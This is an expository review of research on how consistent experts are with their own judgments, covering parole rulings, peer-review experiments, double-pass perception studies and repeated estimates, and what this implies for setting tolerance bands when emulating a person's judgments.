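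The argument fails if afternoon requests are weaker or if harsher judges sit in the afternoon. Investigators can account for differences between judges by comparing each judge's own decisions at different times of day. A difference in the strength of requests is much harder to rule out, and it is the main point of dispute over the best-known study of this kind.

### Parole rulings and meal breaks

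Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges over 50 days. Each judge headed a parole board, with a criminologist and a social worker as advisers. Most requests were for parole, and most of the rest were for changes to the terms of parole or the conditions of imprisonment. A judge heard between 14 and 35 requests a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions.

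The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell steadily to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the break. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the severity of the crime, time served, previous imprisonments, whether a rehabilitation programme was available, the prisoner's sex and ethnicity, and the judge's overall leniency. All eight judges granted more requests at the beginning of a session than at the end.

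Danziger and colleagues suggest that a run of decisions tires judges, who then fall back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. They note that favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes versus 5.2) and had longer written verdicts (90 words versus 47). When their model included both the number of cases heard and the minutes elapsed, only the number of cases was significant. But the two were highly correlated (0.72), so the data can't separate their effects well. The study also can't separate the effects of food and rest, because it recorded only when judges ate, and a break provides both.

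The study's conclusion depends on the order of cases being unrelated to their merits. Danziger and colleagues say that the order nearly always followed the arrival of the prisoners' attorneys, who could not see how earlier cases had gone. The judges chose when to break, but didn't know the details of the next case. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard disputed this account of the order in a 2011 reply, citing informal interviews with people involved in the hearings, including a panel judge. They reported that prisoners without an attorney usually went last in a session and were less likely to get parole, and that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before stopping.

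Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline persists after controlling for whether the prisoner had an attorney. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, points out that they did not report whether the decline was still as large. He adds that controlling for a variable recorded in rough categories may not remove its whole effect, so the effect of sorting cases by merit could also remain after the other controls.

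### An implausibly large effect

Glöckner also objects that the effect is too big. A fall from 65% to 5% is an odds ratio of 35, or a standardised difference (the gap between two groups in standard deviations) of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. Laboratory studies of mental depletion, the explanation that Danziger and colleagues cautiously favour, have found much smaller effects. A replication by 23 laboratories with 2,142 participants found a standardised difference of 0.04, not significantly different from zero. Glöckner concedes that depletion could be stronger in a courtroom than in a laboratory. Still, if the whole fall came from the judges' state of mind, at least 60 of every 100 prisoners would get a different ruling depending on whether they appeared first or last.

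He then showed that a perfectly consistent judge could produce a similar pattern. His simulated judge heard 10,000 requests in random order, 36% of which deserved to succeed. Favourable rulings took 7.37 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.21, as in the real data. Each session lasted up to an hour. If the next case would have run past the hour, the judge took a break and began the next session with it. To do this, a judge needs only a rough guess at how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file.

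Almost any case fits before the break when 15 minutes are left. With five minutes left, only 12% of deserving cases fit, compared with 46% of undeserving ones, so only about 13% of the cases the judge hears at that point deserve to succeed. The long cases, which are more often deserving, move to the start of the next session. The share of favourable rulings therefore falls through each session and jumps after the break, even though the time of day doesn't affect how the judge rules on any case.

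Danziger and colleagues had also left out the last 5% of cases in each session to avoid very small groups. Leaving these cases out made the decline in the simulation steeper. When Glöckner assumed that judges have no idea how long the next case will take, the artifact disappeared. When he then left out the last 5% of cases and let each ruling depend slightly on the previous one, it returned as a decline of about 15 points.

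The simulation doesn't fully explain the pattern, since the simulated judge started sessions at about 45% and the real judges at 65%. The real judges were also lenient at the start of the day, which is hard to explain by postponed cases because a case put off until the next day might go to a different panel. Glöckner estimates that scheduling could account for a drop of between 15 and 45 points, and says fatigue may have contributed to the rest. Nobody has been able to settle the matter with the original records, because the people who gave Danziger and colleagues access prevented them from sharing the data.

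The parole study is therefore poor evidence about how much judges vary. Some of the decline in favorable rulings during a session probably comes from the order in which cases were heard, which could produce that part of the decline even if each judge were perfectly consistent. An emulation trained on these rulings that learned to refuse requests late in a session might be copying a tired judge or a habit of saving long cases for after lunch. A researcher's archive could mislead in the same way, for example if the researcher reads the most promising proposals first.

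### From a shift to a person's total variation

Even an undisputed shift in grant rates between morning and afternoon would not provide most of the information a tolerance band requires. Two judges could each grant 40% of requests in the morning and 30% in the afternoon. Of every 100 requests, the first might always grant 30, always refuse 60, and grant the other ten only in the morning. The second might have a 40% chance of granting any given request in the morning and a 30% chance in the afternoon.

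| | Granted in the morning | Granted in the afternoon | Self-agreement on two random occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 40% | 30% | 95% |
| Second judge | 40% | 30% | 54.5% |

The first judge's rulings can differ only on the ten changeable requests, and only when the two occasions fall at different times of day, which happens half the time. The second judge effectively grants each request with a 35% chance, so two rulings agree with probability 0.35² + 0.65², or about 0.55. The two judges would look identical in court records, but a sensible tolerance band would be narrow for the first and wide enough to accept almost any ruling for the second.

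An average can also hide variation completely. If lunch makes half of the judges more lenient and the other half harsher by the same amount, the average grant rate won't change. A study of mealtimes also can't detect inconsistency caused by a bad night's sleep.

The same arithmetic applies to scores. In the example of the ten proposals, the researcher's single scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.67 points. If scores were 0.3 points lower on average after lunch, and half of the proposals were scored then, that shift alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.15 points and account for 5% of the variance. A laboratory that measured only the lunch effect would set the band less than a quarter as wide as it should be.

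### Repeating cases in ordinary work

With hidden duplicates in ordinary work, an expert would judge the same case twice, as in Dhami's booklets, but under normal conditions with real consequences, as in the parole study. This requires that someone can present the case again unchanged, that the expert doesn't recognise it, and that the second answer harms no one. Parole hearings meet none of these conditions, because a prisoner can't secretly have a second hearing, and the judge would recognise them if they did.

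Written proposals come much closer to meeting the conditions. Each month, a colleague could hide a few proposals the researcher has already scored among the new ones, so that one bad afternoon couldn't affect all the repeats, and ignore the second scores when allocating money. Numerical scores also need fewer repeats than yes-or-no verdicts. If the noise is roughly normal, 50 repeated proposals would give an estimate of its standard deviation with a standard error of about 10%, whereas 50 repeated bail decisions would give a magistrate's rate of self-agreement only to within about ten percentage points either way.

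Asking experts how consistent they are is no substitute for measuring their consistency. Danziger and colleagues surveyed parole board members and attorneys, who were unaware that a case's position in the session was related to its outcome. This is weak evidence about self-knowledge, because scheduling may explain part of the pattern. However, Dhami's magistrates gave equally confident ratings whether or not they repeated their decisions.

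## How consistent scientists and reviewers are with themselves

Retests of journal and grant reviewers seem to be very rare, if any exist, even though a journal could hide duplicates among its manuscripts far more easily than a court could rehear a case. Ward, Jones and Bornmann say in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* that they know of no earlier study that split reviewers' variability into different kinds of noise. The available retests cover related tasks, such as scoring published papers against a checklist, marking exam scripts and identifying specimens.

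### Scoring papers twice

*Reproducibility of radiomics quality score* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Cavallo and colleagues, 2023) tested a 16-item checklist for grading radiomics studies, which extract large numbers of measurements from medical scans. Three raters scored 17 published papers and scored them again a month later. The intraclass correlations between each rater's first and second totals were 0.52, 0.91 and 0.99. With only 17 papers, the true value behind the 0.52 could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers describe the least consistent rater as the less experienced one, but two of the three raters reported having used the checklist only once or twice before, so at least one of the more consistent raters had little practice with it.

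Six other raters, in two groups of three, scored all 33 papers in the study once. The intraclass correlation was 0.30 in the trained group and 0.55 in the untrained group. Raters complained that the checklist did not explain its items clearly. Each rater probably settled on a personal reading of the vague items, which would make them agree with their own earlier scores but not with other people's.

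Similarly, in *An instrument to assess the statistical intensity of medical research papers*, a senior biostatistician scored the same papers twice and gave the same answer on 98.9% of checklist items on average, while pairs of different raters agreed on 91.7% to 95.2%. The biostatistician therefore disagreed with their own earlier answers only 13% to 23% as often as different raters disagreed with each other. For pathologists and fingerprint examiners, the figure is 70% to 80%. But this result comes from one person, and most items on such a checklist are close to questions of fact.

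Perfect retest figures deserve some suspicion. *Tools used to assess the quality of peer review reports* lists a test-retest kappa of 1.00 for an instrument that the *British Medical Journal* used to rate reviewers' reports. Agreement between raters was 0.83 for that version and 0.38 to 0.67 for a later one. Raters who disagree that much with each other seem unlikely to always give a report the same scores twice, so they may have remembered their first scores.

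Grading overall quality is closer to what a reviewer does, and it looks much noisier. In *Quality assessment of expert answers to lay questions about cystic fibrosis*, raters twice graded the content of about 25 answers that experts had written for the public. One rater gave the same grade both times to 11 of 23 answers, with a weighted kappa of 0.02. An emulation of this rater would have almost nothing to learn, because the first set of grades barely predicts the second. The most consistent rater gave the same grade to 19 of 25, with a kappa of 0.56. When the researchers averaged all the raters' grades, 84% of answers got the same grade both times. So a system that closely matches a panel's average may be matching a much more consistent target than any individual panelist.

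### Exam scripts and specimens

Meadows and Billington, in a 2005 review, trace educational research on inconsistent marking back to a 1912 study by Starch and Elliott. In the 1930s, Sir Philip Hartog had 14 experienced examiners mark 15 school-certificate scripts and mark them again 12 to 19 months later, according to the United Press Association's *CHANCE OF PASS*. The examiners changed their verdict of fail, pass or credit in 92 of 210 cases, so their self-agreement was 56%.

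The examining authority had originally given all 15 scripts the same moderate mark, so Hartog's test left out clear passes and clear failures. The 56% is close to the pathologists' 53% for atypia.

A marker's severity seems to last longer than their opinion of a particular script. *Marking consistency over time* describes a ten-year study by Lunz and O'Neill (1997), in which most judges stayed about as lenient or harsh, even after retraining. If Hartog's examiners were like them, most of the changed verdicts came from reading a particular script differently rather than from becoming harsher or more lenient in general. An emulation could then copy a marker's severity from old data with some confidence.

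Retests of markers also show that an old answer can easily influence a new one. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, had two senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts, half of which still carried the first examiner's marks and comments. Removing the marks considerably changed how closely the three sets of marks agreed. A researcher who rescores a proposal with their earlier notes still in the margin is probably not giving an independent second answer.

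Specimens, too, stay the same between one identification and the next. Culverhouse, Williams and colleagues (2003), in *Do experts make mistakes?*, studied people identifying dinoflagellates, single-celled plankton whose species vary a lot in shape and sometimes resemble one another. Trained people can be expected to give a specimen the same label again 67% to 83% of the time, but the consensus between people was only 43%. Experts who routinely made a particular distinction did better, with accuracies of 84% to 95%.

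Dividing one of these disagreement rates by the other would be a mistake, although it works for pathologists, because a whole group agrees less often than two people do. If five people had no lasting differences and each independently picked the usual label 85% of the time, all five would pick it for only 44% of specimens.

### Two committees for the same paper

The best-known experiments on peer review compare different reviewers with each other. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues ran the second experiment as the conference's program chairs and describe it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They recruited twice the usual number of reviewers for each chosen paper and split them at random between two copies, without telling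 the reviewers that a second copy existed.

The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of 882 papers (23.0%). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35.1%. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The 2014 committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

Many of these papers were borderline. The area chairs, who recommended decisions, had marked which ones could reasonably move up or down a category. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted disagreements that such a move would resolve as agreement, the disagreement rate fell to 16.0%. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They chose 29 and 25 papers for special presentations, with only three in common. Not all the disagreements were about borderline papers, since on 24 papers the two committees reached opposite decisions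 even though each was unanimous.

Smaller and older studies also find a lot of disagreement between reviewers. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies of journal reviewing in which the average kappa between reviewers was 0.17. For *A noise audit of the peer review of a scientific article* (2023), Bonavia and Marin-Garcia sent a manuscript that a journal had already accepted to 18 further reviewers. Thirteen recommended accepting it or asking for minor changes, three wanted major changes and two recommended rejection. On three of the items, a different reviewer gave the lowest mark each time, which could be due to either passing lapses of attention or differences in specialism.

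### What disagreement between reviewers implies about one reviewer

Reviewers disagree with each other because of both lasting differences between them and occasion noise, so their disagreement sets an upper limit on the occasion noise. By the formula used for pathologists, a committee that judged the same papers twice, with no memory of the first time, would on average reach a different judgment on at most about 23% of them.

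This limit does not apply to an individual reviewer, who might reverse their own verdict more than 23% of the time, because a committee pools several reviewers' scores and so cancels some of each one's noise. *The Review Lottery* (2026) has the same limitation, since it also compares committees made up of different people. It simulates pairs of committees for ICLR, another machine-learning conference, from 2017 to 2025. With three reviewers per committee, its method matched the disagreement rate NeurIPS observed in 2021. The method can estimate disagreement without sending any paper to two committees.

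Individual scores allow a more direct calculation. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, fitted a simple model to about 6,000 reviewer scores from the 2014 conference:

score = quality of the paper + reviewer's offset + remainder

The offset is the reviewer's general severity, or level noise. On a ten-point scale, the variance was 1.28 for paper quality, 0.24 for the offset and 1.27 for the remainder. Cortes and Lawrence interpret the remainder as the reviewer's subjective opinion of the paper, which may reflect different expertise or a different perspective. But each reviewer scored each paper only once, so the remainder also includes occasion noise.

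If all the remaining variance were occasion noise, a reviewer's scores for the same paper would have a standard deviation of √1.27, or 1.13 points, and 95% of repeat scores would fall within 3.1 points of the first. That limit would be 2.7 points if three-quarters of it were occasion noise, roughly the share for pathologists, and 1.6 points if a quarter were. A band of 3.1 points would accept an emulation that gave an 8 to a paper the reviewer had given a 5. These limits are averages across reviewers, so the limit for an erratic reviewer could be higher than 3.1 points.

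The limit may be wider still, because the model seems to overstate how much reviewers share. For averages of three reviewers, it implies a correlation of 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the correlation between the two committees' average scores was only 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence note that 0.55 is close to 1.28/(1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, but that is the correlation the model implies between two single reviewers. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced each other's scores, in which case the model counted some of their shared opinion as the quality of the paper.

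Occasion noise seems to play a smaller role in Ward, Jones and Bornmann's data. They analysed 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts, who rated each paper good, very good or exceptional and could add tags such as "new finding" or "technical advance". Differences in severity between experts explained 11.5% of the variance, and differences in how they weighted the tagged attributes explained 49.5%. Papers and journals together explained 7%. The remaining 32% or so includes occasion noise, which therefore made up at most about a third of the variation that did not come from the papers or journals.

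This is the best evidence that scientists' lasting tastes in research differ more than pathologists' standards do, and it is encouraging for anyone who hopes to emulate a particular scientist, though it isn't conclusive. The link between tags and ratings is real, because the share due to individual weights fell from 49% to 0.6% when the researchers shuffled the tags among ratings. But the experts chose the tags themselves when they rated the papers. An expert in a generous mood might both call a paper a technical advance and rate it higher, and the model could then count some of that mood as lasting taste. The experts also rated only papers they had chosen to recommend, so differences in quality between papers could explain little of the variation in ratings.

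An emulation of one reviewer could agree with that reviewer more closely than a second reviewer does, because it could learn lasting tastes that the second reviewer doesn't share. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes low agreement between reviewers as an upper bound on the agreement that any external system can reasonably be expected to achieve, but this is too pessimistic for an emulation of one reviewer.

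Reviewers' agreement with each other, like their agreement with themselves, depends on which cases they see. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, the intraclass correlation for ratings was 0.54 in the first phase of a competition and 0.25 in the second, which only the top 35% of applicants could enter. The second phase used different criteria, but part of the drop probably came from removing the weaker applicants.

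### Choosing an analysis

Just as duplicate committees show how much reviewers differ, studies that give many teams the same dataset show how much data analysts differ. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams used 21 different combinations of control variables. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, and 20 teams found a statistically significant effect.

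The spread again reflects both lasting differences, such as a team's training in one family of statistical models, and choices the same team might have made differently in another month. A retest could separate the two, and it would be easier to arrange here than for most research work. An investigator could rename the variables, shuffle the rows and return the data to the same analyst after a year. The investigator couldn't also change the subject, say from football to hospitals, because analysts use their knowledge of the subject to decide what to control for.

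### Proposing hypotheses and planning projects

A clean retest is close to impossible for open-ended work because the first attempt changes the person. A reviewer who scores a manuscript gradually forgets the score, but a scientist who spends a week planning a project reads new papers, learns that some ideas won't work and ends up with a plan. Given the same problem again, the scientist would start from that plan. Differences between the two attempts would then include the effects of what the scientist learned the first time, which the definition of occasion noise excludes.

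The usual ways to keep a scientist's memory of the first plan from affecting the second don't help much. An investigator could wait until the scientist had forgotten the plan, but by then both the scientist's knowledge and the field would have changed. Someone who has worked on a problem for a week will recognize it even if the names are changed, and changing the details that matter makes it a different problem. The scientist would also have to guess whether the investigator wanted the best plan, which may be the old one, or a new one.

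Suppose a scientist lists five hypotheses that might explain a puzzling result, and a year later lists five again, two of which were on the first list. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by counting how many animals they catch twice, and the same arithmetic gives 5 × 5 / 2, or about 12 hypotheses that the scientist might have listed. This assumes that the second list doesn't depend on the first. The true number might be fifty if the scientist remembered two old ideas and repeated them, or eight if the scientist tried not to repeat any. We can't tell which from the lists alone.

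Unlike people, a language model can take the same test repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rated the abstracts of 11,513 papers in three independent runs, and its ratings of a paper had an average standard deviation of 0.227 points. Researchers could measure the spread in an emulation's project plans the same way, but they would still lack the scientist's own spread for comparison.

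Several partial substitutes could provide some information about it:

- **Judging ideas.** The scientist rates a long list of hypotheses, with some of their own reworded among them, and rates the list again months later. Hidden repeats work here, but they measure taste in ideas and not the ability to produce them.
- **Small questions.** The scientist reads a hundred short descriptions of stalled projects and writes down the first thing they would check in each. A two-minute answer teaches them little and is easy to forget, so an investigator could repeat some of the descriptions later. A plan that takes a week may vary more, because early choices affect later ones, or less, because there is time to correct a bad start.
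- **Matched problems.** The scientist plans projects for pairs of similar problems, and the investigator compares a feature of the plans, such as whether they begin with a proof or an experiment. Some of the differences will come from the problems, so this would tend to overstate the noise.

None of these, nor the retests of markers, raters and taxonomists, measures how different a scientist's second plan would have been if they had never made the first. Comparing different scientists' plans for the same problem would give an upper limit on that difference, but these plans vary so much that almost any competent plan would probably fall within it.

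## Laboratory experiments on why the same person's answers vary

Experimental psychologists have studied why a person's answers change by using tasks that can be repeated without the person noticing, such as judging the same faint pattern on a screen a few minutes apart. This wouldn't work with planning a project, because people remember their first plan. The reason for the change affects what a tolerance band means. If a researcher's score for a proposal changes because of momentary randomness, no emulation can predict the change, so the band has to allow for it. If the score changes because the previous proposal was very bad, an emulation given the reading order could predict part of the change. If the researcher has changed their mind, a band wide enough to cover both opinions would accept an emulation that still gives the old one.

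### Repeating trials in secret

The double-pass method is a retest with a large number of very short cases. A typical version, which the vision scientist Peter Neri used, works as follows:

1. On each trial, the participant sees or hears two stimuli. Both contain random noise, like the static on an old television, and one also contains a faint signal. The participant picks the one with the signal.
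2. After 50 trials, the computer repeats the same 50 in a different order, with exactly the same static. Neri's participants didn't notice the repeats.
3. The investigator counts how often the participant was right and how often they gave the same answer to both copies of a trial.
4. From those two percentages, the investigator calculates how strongly the participant responds to the signal and how much noise the participant adds.

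The last step works because the static is the same on both passes and the participant's own noise isn't. *How distinct sources of nuisance variability in natural images and scenes limit human stereopsis*, which describes a double-pass study of depth perception, writes the evidence in the participant's head on the two passes as

D₁ = V + W₁ and D₂ = V + W₂

V is the part of D that the stimulus produces, including any effect of the static. W₁ and W₂ are separate draws of the participant's internal noise. The participant gives one answer if D is above zero and the other if it is below. If the static gives V a standard deviation of 1 and the internal noise has a standard deviation of N, the correlation between D₁ and D₂ is 1/(1 + N²).

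Nobody can observe D directly. But as *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* explains, the percentage of correct answers and the percentage of repeated answers are enough to work out both unknowns. For a participant who is right on 75% of trials, the model gives these figures:

| Internal noise relative to external noise | Same answer on both passes |
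|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 74% |
| 1.35 | 70% |
| 2 | 67% |
| Internal noise only | 62.5% |

In the first row, all the participant's mistakes come from static that happens to look like the signal, so they make the same mistakes on the second pass, and an emulation could learn them. In the last row, the mistakes are unrelated to the stimulus, so the two passes agree only as often as two independent sets of answers would, which is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

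### The size of internal noise

Participants in these experiments typically give the same answer on about three trials in four, compared with one in two if they were guessing. Neri's 2010 analysis covered 419 estimates from 40 participants, in tasks ranging from detecting sounds to judging details of natural scenes. Internal noise averaged 1.35 times the external noise, and at that ratio it produces about 65% of the variance in D. Neri's summary of his research, *Intrinsic noise*, concludes that the answers depended more on processes in the participant's brain unrelated to the stimulus than on the stimulus itself.

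The estimates varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.75, and people with more internal noise were not noticeably worse at detecting the signal. Neri left out the estimates below 0.2 or above 5, about 11% of the total, because the method is unreliable there. In the table, going from a ratio of 2 to no external noise lowers agreement by less than five points, so a small error in measuring agreement can cause a huge error in the ratio. Including the extreme estimates would have raised the average to 1.8.

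These figures don't apply directly to researchers, because Neri's experiments used signals faint enough that people were right on about three trials in four, whereas the ten proposals in the first section ranged from hopeless to excellent. The researcher's noise was 0.67 points, about 0.3 times the standard deviation of the proposals' typical scores, which was about 2.2 points.

Neri later found that internal noise has fatter tails than a normal curve and is closer to a Laplace distribution. Under a Laplace distribution, about 1.4% of answers are more than three standard deviations from the person's typical answer, compared with 0.3% under a normal curve. This would fit the general practitioners' repeated estimates of heart failure risk, more of which were far apart than a normal curve predicts. An emulation that occasionally misses by a lot may therefore be more like the person than it seems.

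Vision scientists already use the double pass much like a tolerance band. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* describes models of five observers, each trained on 3,000 of one observer's answers and tested on another 1,000 stimuli that the observer judged twice. For two of the three model designs, the median gap between the model's agreement with the observer and the observer's self-agreement was about two percentage points or less. The paper treats self-agreement as an upper bound on the model's performance, although Neri and Levi showed that the best possible model can sometimes exceed it. The gap was not statistically significant for any design, but the reported p-values match those of a paired rank test, which can't give a p-value below 0.0625 with five observers, so no gap of any size could have been significant.

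### The influence of earlier trials

Neri's participants saw the repeated trials in a new order, so each trial usually followed a different one the second time. If the previous trial influenced their answers, the double-pass method would count that influence as internal noise. Fründ, Wichmann and Macke measured this influence directly in *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions*. They reanalysed 187,051 trials from 22 observers in four experiments on vision and hearing, and predicted each answer from the current stimulus and the last seven stimuli and answers.

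Trial history had a significant effect on 19 of the 22 observers. On difficult trials, it accounted for an average of 13.7% of the variance that the stimulus and history together produced in the decision, and for 48.2% in one observer. On easy trials, it accounted for 1.4%. These percentages exclude the rest of the internal noise, so history's share of the total variation is smaller.

Knowing the history therefore improved predictions of individual answers only slightly. On difficult trials, a model using only the stimulus predicted 64.8% of answers correctly, and adding the history raised this to 65.5%. To check whether such a small gain was plausible, Fründ and colleagues simulated an observer whose decisions combined independent effects of the stimulus, history and internal noise, and they found a similarly small gain. When the remaining noise is large, a weak influence from the previous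 trial rarely changes the answer.

The effect of earlier trials also differed in direction between experiments. Observers who judged brightness without feedback after each trial tended to switch away from their last answer. In the two experiments with visual masks, most observers mainly switched answers after a mistake. In the hearing task, observers tended to repeat their answers. An emulation that applied a general rule about sequences, such as "people are harsher after a good proposal", could easily shift a particular researcher's scores in the wrong direction.

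Rahnev and colleagues (2015) found in three experiments that confidence also carries over from one judgment to the next, even across different tasks. This matters for a tolerance band based on how difficult the researcher finds each question, because a difficulty rating may partly reflect the previous question.

### Splitting the variation with response times

Response times provide more information about what happens during a decision. In the diffusion decision model, evidence builds up over time until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The average speed of the build-up is called the drift rate, and random fluctuations around it mean that two trials with the same drift rate can end in different answers. In the usual version, the drift rate also varies from trial to trial, which helps explain why people's wrong answers are often slower than their right ones.

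The trial-to-trial variation in drift rate has two possible sources. Some of it belongs to the stimulus, since one patch of static may resemble the signal more than another, and the rest belongs to the person's state at that moment. If the sources are independent, their variances add:

total variance of drift rate = systematic variance + random variance

The choices and response times determine the total variation. The double pass then shows how much of it is systematic and how much is random, because only systematic variation makes the two answers agree more often.

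Ratcliff, Voskuilen and McKoon (2017), in *Internal and External Sources of Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, ran five experiments that repeated each stimulus about a hundred trials later. Participants agreed with themselves more often than their accuracy alone would predict, so some of the variation must have come from the stimuli. Evans, Tillman and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Systematic and random sources of variability in perceptual decision-making*, replied that differences between stimuli could explain these results without any random variation in drift rate, the speed at which evidence accumulates in models of these decisions. They also argued that "noise" in such models is a convenient label for causes nobody has accounted for yet.

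Ratcliff and Smith (2021), in *Estimating Systematic and Random Sources of Variability in Perceptual Decision-Making*, defended the existence of both systematic and random sources but acknowledged that their estimated sizes depend on the model. Kang, Ratcliff and Voskuilen (2020), in *A Note on Decomposition of Sources of Variability in Perceptual Decision-making*, had shown this by analysing the same experiments with the linear ballistic accumulator, which has no random variation during a decision. Trial-to-trial variation then has to account for all the variability, and the random part made up a larger share of it.

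The width of a tolerance band does not depend on this dispute, because the participants' answers differed equally often whichever model is right. The dispute does affect whether learning more about the person's state could narrow the band. If Evans and colleagues are right that noise is a label for unknown causes, an emulation with enough information could in principle predict much of it.

Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability in the Diffusion Decision Model?*, tested whether giving the diffusion model more information reduces the random variation in its drift rate. They used electrode recordings of brain activity from 132 people, made while each person took a word-recognition test in each of 20 sessions. They gave the model facts about each word, such as how common it was, and measures of brain activity on each trial. For studied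 words, these inputs produced variation in drift rate equal to 81% of the random variation in the standard model, and the fuller model fitted the data much better.

Information like this reduced the estimated random variation almost to zero in simulations, but barely reduced it with the real data. Sun and colleagues conclude that some other mechanism was also slowing the wrong answers and that the model counted its effect as random variation. So the experiment doesn't show how much of the noise is truly unpredictable. The most informative brain measurements came more than half a second after the word appeared, while the person was deciding, so an emulation couldn't have used them to predict the answer in advance.

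A cruder measure of state might still help set the band's width. In one motion-judging task, the rate at which people accumulated evidence varied more when their pupils were larger, a sign of arousal. Pupil size could indicate when a person was less likely than usual to repeat an answer, though it would not predict which answer they were about to give.

### Guessing the same quantity twice

Threshold experiments measure changes over minutes, and people have no reason to remember one patch of static. Estimates of facts are more like a researcher's judgments, because people can remember their answers and reason about them. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Vul and Pashler (2008) asked 428 people questions such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then unexpectedly asked one group again immediately and the other three weeks later. The average of a person's two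 guesses was more accurate than either guess alone, and the benefit was larger after three weeks. Steegen and colleagues (2014) replicated the advantage of averaging in a preregistered study.

For any two guesses x₁ and x₂, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus a quarter of the squared distance between them:

error of average = (error₁ + error₂)/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4

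Suppose the true percentage were 30 and someone guessed 50 and then 40. The squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. The average guess of 45 has a squared error of 225. The reduction of 25 is a quarter of the squared gap between the two guesses. This explains why, as Zwaan (2014) recounts, Vul and Pashler expected more benefit from averaging guesses that were further apart.

But the formula doesn't guarantee the average will beat the first guess, because the second guess might be much worse. If people remembered their first guess and moved it up or down at random, averaging would make them less accurate than sticking with the first. The advantage of averaging therefore suggests that the second guess contains information the first didn't. Vul and Pashler interpret the guesses as samples from a probability distribution in the person's mind, which is close to the idea of a response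 distribution.

The larger benefit after three weeks suggests that the immediate guesses were not independent samples. People probably still remembered their first answer or the reasoning behind it, so their second guess repeated many of the same errors, whereas after three weeks they had forgotten more. An immediate retest would therefore make the response distribution look too narrow, and a tolerance band based on it would reject some emulations that are as close to the person as the person's own fresh answers.

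However, these experiments don't measure occasion noise alone. Steegen and colleagues describe Vul and Pashler's participants as having to give a second, *different* guess, which forces some variation. In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig asked people to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and estimate again. This also produced more accurate averages, but the change came from a deliberate search for counterarguments. A laboratory testing a researcher's consistency should ask for their best answer both times, without mentioning the first answer.

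In *The wisdom of the inner crowd in three large natural experiments*, van Dolder and van den Assem (2017) studied guessing competitions in which people entered more than one estimate of the same quantity. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy, especially when some time had passed between them. But the average of many estimates from one person was hardly ever better than the average of two estimates from different people.

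That comparison gives a rough idea of how much of the variation was occasion noise. Averaging many of one person's estimates removes the within-person variance W but leaves B, the variance of people's lasting errors. Averaging two people's estimates leaves (B + W)/2. Errors that everyone shares remain in both cases. If the first method is no better than the second, B is at least as large as W, so occasion noise made up at most about half of the variation between guesses, a smaller share than for pathologists and fingerprint examiners. However, people may have based several entries on the same reasoning, and an error from that reasoning would count as lasting in this calculation even though it might have disappeared a month later.

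The competition entries also suggest that, for quantities like these, a sensible tolerance band would accept answers within a certain factor of the person's, such as 1.5, instead of within a fixed distance. Most entries were too low or only somewhat too high, but a few were enormous, so the ordinary average overestimated the true value by at least 346% and was more accurate than only 10% to 14% of individual entries. The geometric mean, which averages ratios, did much better.

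### Separating errors from changed preferences

A person may answer the same question differently because of a slip or a change of mind. True-and-error models, which the psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues developed mainly to study choices between gambles, separate the two using questions repeated both within and between sessions. The models assume that a person has one true answer to each question during a session and sometimes reports the other by mistake, but that the true answer may change between sessions.

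Suppose a researcher gives yes-or-no verdicts on 100 proposals in the morning, with each proposal appearing twice in disguise, and does the same a month later. Within a session, the two verdicts on a proposal differ only if exactly one of them is a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is *e*, this happens with probability

*d* = 2*e*(1 − *e*)

If 18 of the 100 pairs of verdicts differ within each session, *e* is 0.10. Between sessions, a verdict from the first month and one from the second differ either because of a mistake or because the true answer changed. If *c* is the share of true answers that changed, the rate of disagreement between sessions is

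*D* = *d* + *c*(1 − 2*d*)

If 26 of the 100 verdicts differ between sessions, *c* is (0.26 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.36), or 0.125. So the researcher changed their mind about 12 or 13 proposals, and most of the 26 differences come from slips.

The pattern of all four verdicts provides a check. The clearest sign of a changed mind is two yeses in one month and two noes in the other. With these numbers, the model predicts that about ten proposals will show that pattern. If the researcher had never changed their mind and mistakes alone had caused a 26% disagreement rate, only about three would.

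The calculation assumes that the two mistakes within a session are independent, but memory can make them dependent. If the researcher recognised some of the morning's repeats and deliberately gave the same verdict, only nine pairs might differ within a session. The model would then estimate *c* at 21% and count many ordinary slips as changes of mind.

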